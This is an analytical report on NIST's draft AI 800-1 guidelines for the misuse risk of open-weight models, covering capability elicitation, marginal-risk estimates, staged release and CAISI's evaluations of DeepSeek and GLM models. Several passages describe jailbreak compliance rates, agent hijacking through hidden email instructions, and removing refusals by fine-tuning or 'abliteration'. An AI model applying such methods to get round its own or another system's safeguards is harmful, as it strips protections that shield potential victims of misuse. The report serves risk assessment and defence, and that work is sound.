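The institute also suggests testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards and inside a larger system. The version without safeguards is the closest to what a determined downstream modifier would have, and testing it shows what the model can do when it does not refuse. Testing the version with safeguards shows how much they hold back. This is useful even for open weights, because some developers try to train models so that safeguards are harder to remove by fine-tuning, and a red team with the weights can check whether this works. Results can also change when the model is part of a larger system. A model that writes harmless emails may become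 more of a concern once it can also read a company's inbox and send messages by itself.

Under Practice 4.2, developers should also consider what others may publish about defeating the safeguards and how quickly they themselves could respond. Developers cannot update copies of an open-weight model already in circulation, so a safeguard that lasts only until someone posts a workaround protects an open model for much less of its life than a closed one.

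The institute words Practice 4.1 more firmly than Practice 4.2. Practice 4.1 tells developers to maximise performance, while Practice 4.2 asks them to "consider" testing different levels of access and a version without safeguards. The guidelines are voluntary, so this difference has no legal effect. But the tests in Practice 4.2 are among the most useful in the draft for open weights, and a developer could follow its wording without running either of them.

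### Adding tools to the test

Appendix C sorts tests by the environment in which a model works. In the simplest, the model answers fixed questions and testers score the answers. In the next, it can also use tools, for example to write and run Python code during a maths problem, or to answer a biology question with the software a biologist would use. In the third, the model works in a computer environment with a command line, a text editor and perhaps a network. It might have to break into another machine, or train a small AI model that the testers then score on hidden data.

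The other environments involve people, physical equipment or simulations. For example, a model can advise someone carrying out a laboratory procedure. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that tests with tools may better indicate how a system would perform under realistic conditions.

Under Appendix C, developers can test one hard step of a dangerous multi-step project by itself, and weak performance there can strongly indicate that the model would fail at the whole project. This inference holds only if nothing else, such as a tool, can do that step. A language model that is bad at long multiplication can still prepare accurate accounts if it has a calculator. Before treating failure at one step as evidence about the whole project, testers would need to give the model any tool that could plausibly do the step for it.

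For chemical and biological tests, Appendix D suggests giving models the tools that human experts use, including literature search, connections to laboratory equipment and bioinformatics software (programs for analysing biological data such as DNA sequences). Testers could also connect specialised scientific models for safe stand-in tasks, or copies of commercial services such as DNA synthesis, sandboxed so that the model's actions have no outside effect.

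Joint pilot studies by the US and UK safety institutes provide some evidence that such adaptation matters. Models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks when they had a Python sandbox and bioinformatics packages. The draft cites the institutes' tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 but does not report how much the tools helped.

The appendix also covers inputs other than text. A model that can interpret photographs may be able to spot badly assembled equipment or read an experimental result, and a text-only test would miss these abilities. The institute thought voice might also become relevant, since people's hands are often occupied in a laboratory.

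Appendix D also suggests using more computing power at run time. Appendix E describes two ways to combine repeated attempts. Testers can take a majority vote, or they can keep the best answer if they can check which attempts succeeded.

The choice between them can matter a great deal. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If solving the puzzle reveals a password, an attacker knows which attempt worked. A majority vote would be useless here because most attempts fail. But voting helps when a model is usually right. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote among 11 independent answers is correct about 75% of the time.

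The number of attempts should therefore depend on the attack. An attacker can try an exploit thousands of times on a copy of a program at home, but may get only one chance against a closely watched bank. The institute makes a similar distinction and suggests that testers record or control for computing costs so that comparisons between models are fair.

### Tests with human participants

In Appendix D, the U.S. AI Safety Institute also advises on designing uplift studies. It suggests recruiting participants whose skills match the attacker's, giving them time to learn to use the model, and testing their initial skills instead of relying on what they report. It also suggests running laboratory studies long enough for several attempts, since people often improve after failing.

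The institute also suggests looking closely at the best performers. If AI help makes no difference to 95 participants but turns 5 into competent practitioners, the average will barely change, although the 5 may matter most. Studies need enough participants to rule out an effect of worrying size, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues probably had too few.

Appendix D offers little on fine-tuning, however. Its evaluation advice covers search systems, tools and extra computing, but not further training. Elsewhere, the appendix recognises that a developer could filter dangerous biology out of the training data and an attacker could later train the model on it, but it describes this as a risk if someone steals the weights. The Evo case showed that public weights make such training possible without theft.

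### Elicitation in cyber tests

Cyber tests are easier to automate, because a model can attack a practice system without harming anyone and software can check whether the attack worked. Many use a "capture the flag" format, in which the solver looks for a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. Appendix E gives more detail on elicitation for such tests than the rest of the draft does.

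Testers first split the tasks into a development set and a test set. They use the development tasks to try different prompts and scaffolds, read the transcripts to see why attempts failed, and choose the scaffold that does best. Then they run that scaffold on the test tasks, which they have not used before.

Without the split, testers could mistake a lucky result for a real improvement. If they tried 30 scaffolds on the same 100 tasks and reported the best result, the top scaffold might just have happened to suit those tasks. Fine-tuning the model on the test tasks would likewise show how well it can memorise them, and Practice 4.1 already warns against overlap between training and test data.

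Still, a strict split can understate some threats. It measures how well an adapted model handles new tasks, but an attacker with one target may spend months adapting a model to that target alone. For such an attacker, a test that lets the system practise on a close copy of the target might be more realistic.

For tools, the U.S. AI Safety Institute lists a code interpreter, a debugger, a file editor, a web browser and a decompiler, which turns a finished program back into something like its source code. It recommends giving the model tools comparable to those a human expert would use, and telling the model in the first prompt that it has them. It also advises testers to check the transcripts for tools the model tried to use but lacked, and to install them before retesting. A model may fail a task only because it lacked a standard program that an attacker would install in minutes.

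The tests need to be hard and varied enough. If a bare model already solves 97 of 100 puzzles, fine-tuning can add at most 3, however much it improves the model. A test made up entirely of one type of software flaw may show little about others. Solutions to public puzzles are often online, so they may be in a model's training data, or the model can look them up during the test.

### Gains after release

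Appendix D notes that after a model's release, users may discover improvements or use tools that nobody considered during testing. It suggests that developers forecast how performance may rise as tools and scaffolds improve. Appendix E similarly suggests that developers can form "evidence-based hypotheses" about how much further elicitation might add after release, and include these in their assessment of the model. If a model differs so much from its predecessors that existing scaffolds may suit it badly, the developer may use a larger estimate of that gain.

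The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that attackers and the wider security community will all experiment with a model once it is released, and that evaluators "cannot realistically recreate this decentralized development process" in the time they have. It adds that the field still needs better methods for estimating the size of the effect.

This admission means that even a careful test can only give a starting point. In the meantime, the institute recommends that developers watch how people adapt deployed models and use the findings in later tests. The advice is reasonable for a company with a series of models, but it comes too late for an open-weight model already in circulation. When testing a new model, the developer has to rely on how people adapted older ones.

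### A worked example

In a hypothetical example of these steps, a developer wants to know how well its model, Heron, could break into computer systems without human help. The testers have 140 capture-the-flag puzzles that have never been online. They use 40 for development and keep 100 for the test.

| Version of Heron | Test puzzles solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Bare model, no tools, one attempt | 11 |
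| Standard tools and a basic scaffold | 26 |
| Standard tools and the scaffold that did best in development | 33 |
| The same tools and scaffold, after 20 working days of fine-tuning | 41 |

A developer that tested only the bare model could truthfully report that Heron failed 89% of the puzzles, even though the adapted version solves almost four times as many as the bare model. Any figure above 41 is an estimate.

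The testers first allow for the gap between their effort and an attacker's. During fine-tuning, Heron solved 37 puzzles after 5 days' work, 39 after 10 and 41 after 20, so each doubling of effort added 2. They assume that a serious criminal group could spend 160 days, which is three more doublings. If the trend continues, Heron would then solve 47.

For later gains, they look at Kestrel, an older open-weight model (also invented). Before its release, testers got Kestrel to solve 20 of the same 100 puzzles. Eighteen months later, with the best tools, scaffolds and fine-tuned copies that other people had published, it solved 29. There are at least three ways to apply this history to Heron:

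- Kestrel gained 9 puzzles. Adding 9 to Heron's 47 gives 56.
- Kestrel's score rose by 45%. Raising Heron's 47 by the same percentage gives 68.
- Kestrel's failures fell from 80 to 71, or by about 11%. Cutting Heron's 53 failures by the same share leaves 47, so it would solve 53.

If the developer had decided in advance not to publish the weights if the estimate reached 60, it could publish under two of the methods but not under the third. The draft gives no reason to prefer any of them. The institute also describes a margin of safety for this kind of uncertainty, but the developer must choose its size.

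Several other judgements affect the result. The 160 days came from a guess about one type of attacker. If the testers looked only six months ahead, when Kestrel had reached 24, they would add 4 puzzles instead of 9 and get 51. They may also be counting some gains twice, because part of Kestrel's improvement could have come from people who spent longer on fine-tuning, which the allowance for the effort gap already covers. Kestrel is also only one model, and Heron might improve much more or hardly at all.

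Chance also affects the measured 41. With 100 puzzles, the margin of error is about 10 either way, larger than the 6 for the effort gap or the 9 for later gains. More puzzles would reduce this error, but would not help the testers determine whether 160 days or 18 months was the right assumption.

A score of 56 would be more useful for comparing Heron with human experts, or with other models that the testers have adapted just as thoroughly, than for estimating what share of real systems Heron could break into. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that these puzzles are smaller and simpler than real software, and that their designers made them to be solvable.

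### What the draft leaves to the developer

The draft's testing advice is least developed on fine-tuning, even though this is the change that open weights make easiest. The measurement guidance mentions it only in passing, in the list of ways to maximise performance and in the definition of elicitation for cyber tests. The institute does not say how much data or computing power to use, how skilled the testers should be, or when they can stop. Nor does it distinguish fine-tuning that makes a model more willing to answer from fine-tuning that teaches it something new. Testers need to account for both, because they could otherwise mistake a refusal for inability or assume that a model cannot be taught a skill it lacks.

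The draft's advice on tools is better. The advice to provide whatever a human expert would use should last longer than the lists of examples, because it covers new tools as experts adopt them. The lists date from January 2025 and will age quickly as AI agents improve. The advice is still incomplete, since a model might make good use of a tool that no human would choose.

The draft guidelines set no time limit on forecasts. An assessor could look six months or five years ahead, and for open weights neither is obviously right, because the files can circulate indefinitely. A sensible limit might be when better open models are likely to make the model irrelevant to attackers, but that would require a second forecast, about other developers' releases.

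Some of this vagueness is justified. The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes methods for measuring misuse risk as still immature, and a fixed fine-tuning budget could be too high for one model and far too low for another. The institute also expects practices to vary with a developer's size and resources. This is fair to small developers, but it suits open-weight models poorly. If a university laboratory and a large company publish equally capable models, the same attackers can download both and do as much with either one, even if the university had a smaller budget for testing.

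The institute could have kept this flexibility and still required developers to state their assumptions. It nearly does this for red-teaming, asking developers to document the team's expertise, resources, access and time. For capability tests, it asks for enough detail to reproduce each evaluation, but its examples, such as prompts and settings, don't include scaffolds or fine-tuning. A short record of the days spent, data used, tools provided, attempts allowed and the period the forecast covers would let outsiders see whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. OpenAI had to make many of these choices itself when it tested gpt-oss before release by fine-tuning it for harmful purposes.

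Later guidance covers parts of the problem. In January 2026, NIST published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks. It covers choosing tests, running them and reporting the results, for AI agents as well as language models, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network on AI evaluation, also deals only with automated tests. It includes elicitation experiments in the design of a test, before evaluators write the code and run it. In November, NIST announced a separate draft on uplift in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

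## NIST's draft guidelines: comparing risks and deciding on release

Developers need something to compare a test score with before they can use it to decide on release. The second draft of NIST AI 800-1, from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, covers only marginal risk. It gives several ways to estimate that risk, one with a numerical example, and then advises developers on whether to release a model, delay its release or limit who can use it.

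### What attackers already have

Under Practice 1.3, developers estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be for each threat profile (a description of who might misuse the model, how, and for what purpose). The baseline is the "alternative tools already available to threat actors", including existing models and other digital tools. Developers should also consider how many people might want to cause the harm, what physical resources they would need, and how well society could defend itself.

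NTIA's three conditions compare a model separately with closed models, other technology and earlier open releases. Practice 1.3 uses a single baseline, which will usually be the best tool an attacker can already get. The institute does not specify whether developers should include older open-weight models in that baseline as originally released or, more fairly, as attackers have since modified them.

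The baseline also differs between attackers, so an average across all of them would hide how much a model helps each one. In Appendix D, on chemical and biological misuse, the U.S. AI Safety Institute calls the added risk the "counterfactual effect". It notes that some attackers, such as those with professional laboratories, may already be likely to succeed by certain routes, so a model would help them less. A group with a 90% chance of success without the model could gain at most 10 percentage points. An amateur starting at 1% could gain much more, but might still lack the equipment, and the institute points out that overcoming technical barriers alone may have limited effect.

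### The 20% example

For cyberattacks, Appendix E suggests first estimating the harm that a category of attack already causes. Developers can use published data on losses and add indirect costs such as lost revenue and spending on defence. Where the data are poor, they can combine estimates from independent experts. Developers then estimate how much the model would increase that harm.

In the institute's example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack now takes 80% as long, so the attacker can carry out 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion, the added risk is 0.25 times the baseline. For a type of attack that costs $400 million a year, that would be another $100 million.

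More generally, if the model automates a share *s* of the attacker's time, the added risk is *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) times the baseline.

| Share of time automated | Attacks in the same time | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the institute's example) | 1.25 times as many | 0.25 × baseline |
| 50% | 2 times as many | 1 × baseline |
| 80% | 5 times as many | 4 × baseline |
| 90% | 10 times as many | 9 × baseline |

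This makes the result very sensitive to the tools a model is given. Suppose a model on its own can automate 20% of the work, but can automate 80% with a good scaffold. The share is four times as large, but the added risk is sixteen times as large, so a developer that left out the scaffold would badly underestimate the risk.

Automation is one of three effects that the U.S. AI Safety Institute describes. A model can also raise attackers' success rate ("attainment") or let more people attempt an attack ("accessibility"). The institute does not explain how to combine the three effects, but multiplying them makes sense if they are independent. For example, 25% more attempts per attacker, a 10% higher success rate and 20% more attackers would give 1.25 × 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.65 times the baseline harm.

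The institute warns that real effects are unlikely to be this simple. The example assumes perfect efficiency, but an attacker who spends a quarter of the saved time checking the model's work saves only 15%, which allows about 18% more attacks. Harm may also grow less than proportionally, because attackers tend to pick easy targets first and each additional one may be harder to break into. Or it may grow more than proportionally, because cheaper attacks could attract more attackers. The institute recommends working out whether these effects raise or lower the estimate and correcting for them, but gives no method.

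For rare but very damaging attacks, the institute suggests multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood. If an attack would cost $10 billion and a model raises its yearly probability from 1% to 1.5%, the added risk is $50 million a year. That half-point increase would probably come from expert judgement, and if the experts were off by half a point in either direction, the true figure could be zero or $100 million.

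These methods also have the moving-baseline problem that NTIA ran into, because current harm already includes whatever earlier models have contributed.

### Learning from proxy models

Developers can also compare a model with proxy models, which are similar models already in use. Under Practice 1.1, they do this before training to forecast the new model's capabilities. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends widely used and studied proxies. Developers should find out how often people misuse these proxies, how much the proxies help with real tasks and how well their safeguards work. If a weaker model already presents a risk, the developer should prioritize measuring that risk in the new one. If the forecast is uncertain, the developer should consider testing more often during training and planning for more protective measures.

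Proxies can also save money on testing. In an example in Appendix D, laboratory studies have found that model A gives enough uplift for a dangerous task. Model B does significantly worse than A on laboratory troubleshooting questions, so its developer might conclude that B's risk is manageable. The institute considers this approach especially valuable for organisations with limited resources.

The example is weaker than it looks, because a model can perform worse than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. If A helped 60 of 100 participants succeed and the developer's limit was 20, B could do much worse than A and still exceed the limit. A better proxy would be a model that gave little uplift in a good laboratory study, because scoring lower than that model would be evidence of low risk.

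Open-weight models are also harder to compare because two that perform equally at release may respond very differently to modification. Suppose two invented models, Plover and Dunlin, each solve 30 of 100 security puzzles. Dunlin's weights have been public for a year with no reports of serious misuse, so Plover's developer uses Dunlin as a proxy and expects a similar record. But after ten days of the same fine-tuning, Dunlin solves 34 puzzles and Plover solves 52.

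This could happen in several ways. Dunlin's developer may already have trained it heavily on security tasks, leaving little to gain. Plover may be the more capable model overall but have had security material filtered out of its training data, and an attacker can put that material back. Or Plover may be better at following long sequences of steps, an advantage that would show up only once someone gave it tools.

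A closed model used as a proxy can also mislead, because its misuse record partly reflects its developer's filters, monitoring and account bans. If those safeguards blocked most attempts at misuse, a low rate of misuse is weak evidence of what would happen with public weights.

In its first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute was somewhat stricter about proxies. It allowed developers to rely on a proxy's results if the two models were similar across a broad range of evaluations, and asked them to record other meaningful differences. The second draft keeps the general advice to account for differences between the models but drops the requirement of broad similarity. Neither draft recommends comparing how much the models gain from fine-tuning or tools. Developers could do this by briefly fine-tuning both models in the same way, giving them the same scaffold, and comparing their scores again.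 That would reduce the savings from using a proxy, but it would probably have caught the problem with Plover.

### From residual risk to a decision

Practice 5.2 deals with residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Developers estimate it from their own test results and the comparison with proxies. They should also consider whether the planned release would change how many people have access to the model, or how much access they have. The same model can have a much higher residual risk with public weights than behind an API, so the developer needs an estimate for the kind of release it plans.

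Under Practice 5.3, a developer that cannot adequately manage the risk should decide whether to modify or delay the release. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests considering adding safeguards, taking more time to improve the risk estimate, or making the release more limited. It also suggests looking for ways to release the model that provide real-world evidence without significant misuse risk.

The institute also suggests leaving a margin of safety, partly because attackers may later learn to misuse or "augment the model after it is deployed" and to get around its safeguards. The margin should be larger for more severe or less certain risks. For open weights, irreversibility may be the best reason for a larger margin, but the institute doesn't list it.

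In the earlier Heron example, the allowances for attackers' extra effort and later improvements already provided a margin of safety. A developer that added a separate margin for later improvements on top of them would be counting those improvements twice.

A margin also needs a limit to measure it from. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft described the margin as the gap between the estimated risk and the organisation's risk tolerance. The second draft redefined it as a buffer between the estimated risk and the real-world risk expected after release. The new definition is confusing because a developer cannot choose how wrong its estimate will be, whereas it can choose how far below its limit to stay. The second draft still asks developers to document that the risk is within their tolerance, so the older definition is still easier to apply.

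### An API first, weights later

In Appendix B, a list of possible protective measures, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers consider offering a model through an API to understand its effects before publishing the weights. This resembles Anthony Barrett's proposal to NTIA. During the API stage, the developer can see what people ask for, which jailbreaks work and whether users find abilities that the testers missed, and it can still withdraw the model.

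But API customers cannot modify a model as freely as people with the weights can, and a patient attacker may wait for the weights to be released. Six months on an API without incident would therefore be decent evidence about ordinary use and common jailbreaks, but weak evidence about modified copies. Offering fine-tuning through the API would provide more evidence about modification, but the institute warns that customers might use it to train the model on dangerous tasks or make it refuse less often.

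The developer can partly fill this gap by giving trusted outsiders more access than ordinary customers get. Practice 6.4 suggests supporting vetted researchers, including by giving them versions of a model with fewer safeguards.

A staged release can also give defenders time to fix some software flaws before attackers find them. In Appendix E, the institute describes giving a model that is good at finding such flaws to verified organisations first. It cautions that many organisations are slow to install fixes and that some old systems can no longer receive them.

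NIST sets no minimum length for the API stage and does not define which results should stop a developer from releasing the weights. A developer that has already announced a publication date could run a short trial, learn little and still say it had followed the advice. The trial would be more useful if the developer decided beforehand what evidence would change its plans.

### Safeguards that resist fine-tuning

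Appendix B also suggests training models in ways that make it harder for later fine-tuning to remove their safeguards. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model so that such fine-tuning works less well. If this works, an attacker needs more data, computing power or skill.

Developers can also remove dangerous knowledge, so that a model can give little dangerous help even if it stops refusing requests. They can filter the material out of the training data or use "unlearning", which tries to weaken the knowledge after training. In Appendix D, the U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that a model trained on filtered data may still work out some of the missing biology from related subjects, and that the gaps can hinder legitimate researchers.

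The institute says safeguards are often "brittle" and vary widely in effectiveness, and it tells developers to get evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of 2026 still warned that fine-tuning can weaken a released model's protections. Until a developer has good evidence to the contrary, it is safest to assume that resistant training may only slow attackers down, and to base the release decision on what the model could do without that training.

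To test such a safeguard, a red team should try several fine-tuning methods, including some that the developer did not train against. The safeguard might survive 500 steps of one method but fail after 50 steps of another. For open weights, the effort required by the easiest successful method matters more than the average, because one person can share the resulting model with everyone.

### What changed between the drafts

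NIST published the first draft of the guidelines four days before the NTIA report, and the two seemed to give different advice. NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being, while the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft advised developers to increase access to a model, including by releasing its weights, "only when misuse risks are adequately managed".

NIST said that the second draft put more emphasis on marginal risk. The main differences are these:

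| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | Developers compare the help a model gives with the alternatives an attacker has | The same comparison, with marginal risk now defining the scope of the whole document |
| Unacceptable risk | Developers set a threshold for each threat profile | Developers consider their risk tolerance when planning protections |
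| Risk too high at release | Modify, delay or cancel | Modify or delay |
| Publishing weights | Consider when it is appropriate | Consider an API stage first |
| Theft of weights | A general objective | An objective that applies "if necessary" |
| Other organisations | Mentioned, but not the focus | Separate advice for hosting platforms, downstream modifiers and others |

The second draft is more favorable to open models, but it drops some advice that suited them. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute told developers to assess what an attacker could do with a model's weights and the ability to connect it to other tools. The second replaces this with general advice to get the best performance out of the model. Including fine-tuning in that advice is an improvement, but the draft no longer explicitly states that the attacker may have the weights.

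The first draft also advised developers to define how long red-team results should hold, and to assume that attackers would have access to anything published in that time. The second draft keeps the advice to consider information that may become public but drops the time period. This omission weakens the guidance for open weights, which may circulate for years.

### Comments from both sides

Supporters of open models wanted NIST to follow NTIA. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, a submission from a technology policy think tank, Jung (2024) called the first draft "inherently hostile" to open models. His strongest point was that some of the advice could not apply to open models, because a developer cannot prevent the theft of weights it gives away or roll back a model that people have already downloaded. He asked for separate guidelines for open and closed models.

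The draft did address marginal risk, although Jung argued that it ignored it. In Practice 1.2, NIST told developers to compare the help a model would give an attacker with other resources available to the attacker. Jung overlooked this, though he acknowledged that two other practices compared a new model with existing ones. He was also wrong that the draft mentioned weighing benefits only in a footnote, since Practice 2.1 told developers to weigh them against misuse risks when setting their thresholds. His broader complaint is stronger, because NIST said little in its advice on release about what people would lose if a developer kept its weights private.

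Other groups had similar concerns. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, supported NTIA's marginal-risk framework and thought several practices might need to vary with a model's openness. ICLE, a law and economics centre, thought the draft's approach to risk was too restrictive. A research fellow at the Mercatus Center (2024), writing in a personal capacity, complained that NIST had treated open-source AI as "something of an inconvenient afterthought".

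The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI, concentrated on who should be responsible for what. It accepted that developers of open models should red-team and fine-tune them for safety before release, and provide safety tools and guides for the people who adapt them. But it argued that these developers "cannot control how others may choose to use or modify their work", and that NIST should give some responsibility to other organisations. The AI Alliance later said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

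In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asks more of parties other than the initial developer. Hosting platforms can set terms of service and look for evidence of misuse, and downstream modifiers can use the initial developer's information to manage risks in their own products. For models with public weights, the institute suggests that developers set up a way to receive reports of misuse and work with platforms to deal with versions intended for harm. These measures should help with careless businesses and harmful copies on public sites, but they will do little about someone who fine-tunes a model in private to commit a crime. Whether that person has the weights still depends on the initial developer's decision to publish them.

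Those who wanted stricter guidance also thought NIST should treat open models differently, but for the opposite reason. In *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, recognised that open models have significant benefits but wanted developers to consider alternatives to open release and to assess highly capable models more thoroughly before publishing the weights. They also recommended against publishing the weights of any model more capable than all existing ones.

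NIST did not adopt that last rule. The rule would be simple to state and would always leave some time to study a capability in closed models before it became freely available. But a model might be average overall and the best in the world at finding software flaws, so the rule would need to specify whether overall capability or capability in a particular subject counts. It would also allow the release of a dangerous model as soon as a slightly better closed one existed.

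Schuett and colleagues also doubted that developers could estimate risk well enough to compare it directly with a risk threshold. They preferred thresholds for capabilities, such as a score on a benchmark or in an uplift study, above which a developer would need adequate protections before release. NIST partly adopted this approach in its second draft, asking developers to match expected capabilities with protections but not to set specific capability thresholds.

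Replies to the second draft were more favourable, though they did not all concern open weights. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the draft "a marked improvement" and welcomed its fuller advice on weighing benefits against risks. It also wanted more independent experts involved and better protection of users' privacy during monitoring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) asked NIST to add AI agents to its list of challenges.

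The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) made the most useful request concerning open weights. It asked NIST to tell companies to decide what risk is unacceptable before they measure it, and to add an appendix of release options with different levels of access and openness. The first change would restore much of what the institute had removed from the July draft. It would also make the margin of safety easier to use and give developers a fixed threshold to check against as the baseline rises. Without this change, a developer can see its results first and then decide that they are acceptable.

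### Status in December 2026

NIST published the second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which NIST had cited as one of its reasons for writing the guidelines. NIST continued to accept comments until 15 March but appears not to have published a final version since. Its page on the guidelines still lists the second draft as open for comment, with the 2025 deadline. Developers can follow the draft if they wish, but NIST appears not to have answered the requests for fixed risk limits and clearer release options.

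## Federal evaluations of released open-weight models since 2025

CAISI tested several open-weight models while its guidelines on misuse risk were still in draft. The five assessments discussed here all concern Chinese models. CAISI compared these models closely with leading American ones, but it has published little about what they could do after others modified them.

### Encouraging open models and testing foreign ones

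The White House released America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. A year earlier, NTIA had advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. The White House went further in the plan, telling agencies to encourage open-source and open-weight models, though it left each developer to decide whether to publish. It also asked NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt these models.

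The plan recommended more than 90 federal actions and named NIST in over 25 of them, according to slides by NIST (2026). One was to build and maintain evaluations of AI risks to national security. Another was to study leading Chinese models and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of how closely they follow Communist Party talking points and censorship. The slides also list tracking "strategic competition between the U.S. and China on AI" among CAISI's main areas of work.

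CAISI therefore tests Chinese models to see both how dangerous they are and how far behind they are. The same benchmarks can help with both, but a ranking of models does not show how much risk a particular release adds.

CAISI's agreements with leading American developers give it access to models before and after deployment, and waive terms of service so that it can try to jailbreak the models. It usually gets foreign open-weight models at the same time as everyone else. Some of the government's findings may stay private. CAISI chairs a taskforce that includes the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, and one of the taskforce's goals is to pass results to national security officials.

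### DeepSeek in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, CAISI published a report comparing DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The American models' lead was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also found that R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

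The jailbreak result is useful to a company that plans to run R1-0528 without modifying it. It matters less for someone who intends to misuse a model, since they could remove the refusals from any of the open models, including gpt-oss.

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the other models in mathematics, and both it and GPT-5.5 scored 96% on one competition. It was far behind GPT-5.5 on a set of hacking puzzles (32% against 71%) and on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language (44% against 78%).

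To combine these results, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the chance of model *i* solving task *j* is

p<sub>ij</sub> = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. CAISI then reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds by ten.

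DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800, Opus 4.6 about 1,000 and GPT-5.5 about 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro means its odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months because DeepSeek V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that much earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old, so the choice of tests changed the apparent lag by about six months. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included two whose questions were not public.

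But the estimate applies only to the model as DeepSeek released it, and CAISI mentioned no test of a fine-tuned version. American models had gained roughly 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. Doubling a model's odds of success adds about 120 points on the same scale. If modifications doubled DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds across all the tests, the lag would shrink by about two months.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was also fairly cheap to run. It cost less on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Low cost helps an attacker who can make many attempts. However, CAISI used the developers' API prices, and someone who runs the weights privately pays for hardware instead.

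### GLM-5.2 and its safeguards

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July, and CAISI (2026) announced the findings nine days later. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is much more detailed than the one on DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
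|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (exploiting browser flaws) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

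On the science questions, all five models score within about five points of each other. The gaps are much larger on ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The score counts milestones, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses.

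CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It rated the model close to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and close to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber ability. Based on release dates, GLM-5.2 lagged behind those models by about six months overall and four months in cyber.

Whether GLM-5.2 refused a request depended heavily on how testers framed it. CAISI sent the model 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But the model refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for working exploits without stating a criminal purpose, so an attacker might not need to remove the safeguards.

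GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored only willingness and detail, so a detailed but wrong answer would count as compliance. The results don't show whether GLM-5.2 would help anyone make a weapon.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in content such as an email so that an AI assistant follows them. None of 31 public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. This is reassuring for people who use the model as an assistant, but it has little to do with the risk that users will deliberately misuse the model.

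### Testing the model as published

CAISI stated that it had not tested any version with the model's own safeguards removed. It warned that open-weight models are vulnerable to "abliteration", an edit to the weights that suppresses refusals, and to other methods with the same effect. Its safeguard results measured how easily people could misuse the model through prompts alone, so CAISI described them as a lower bound.

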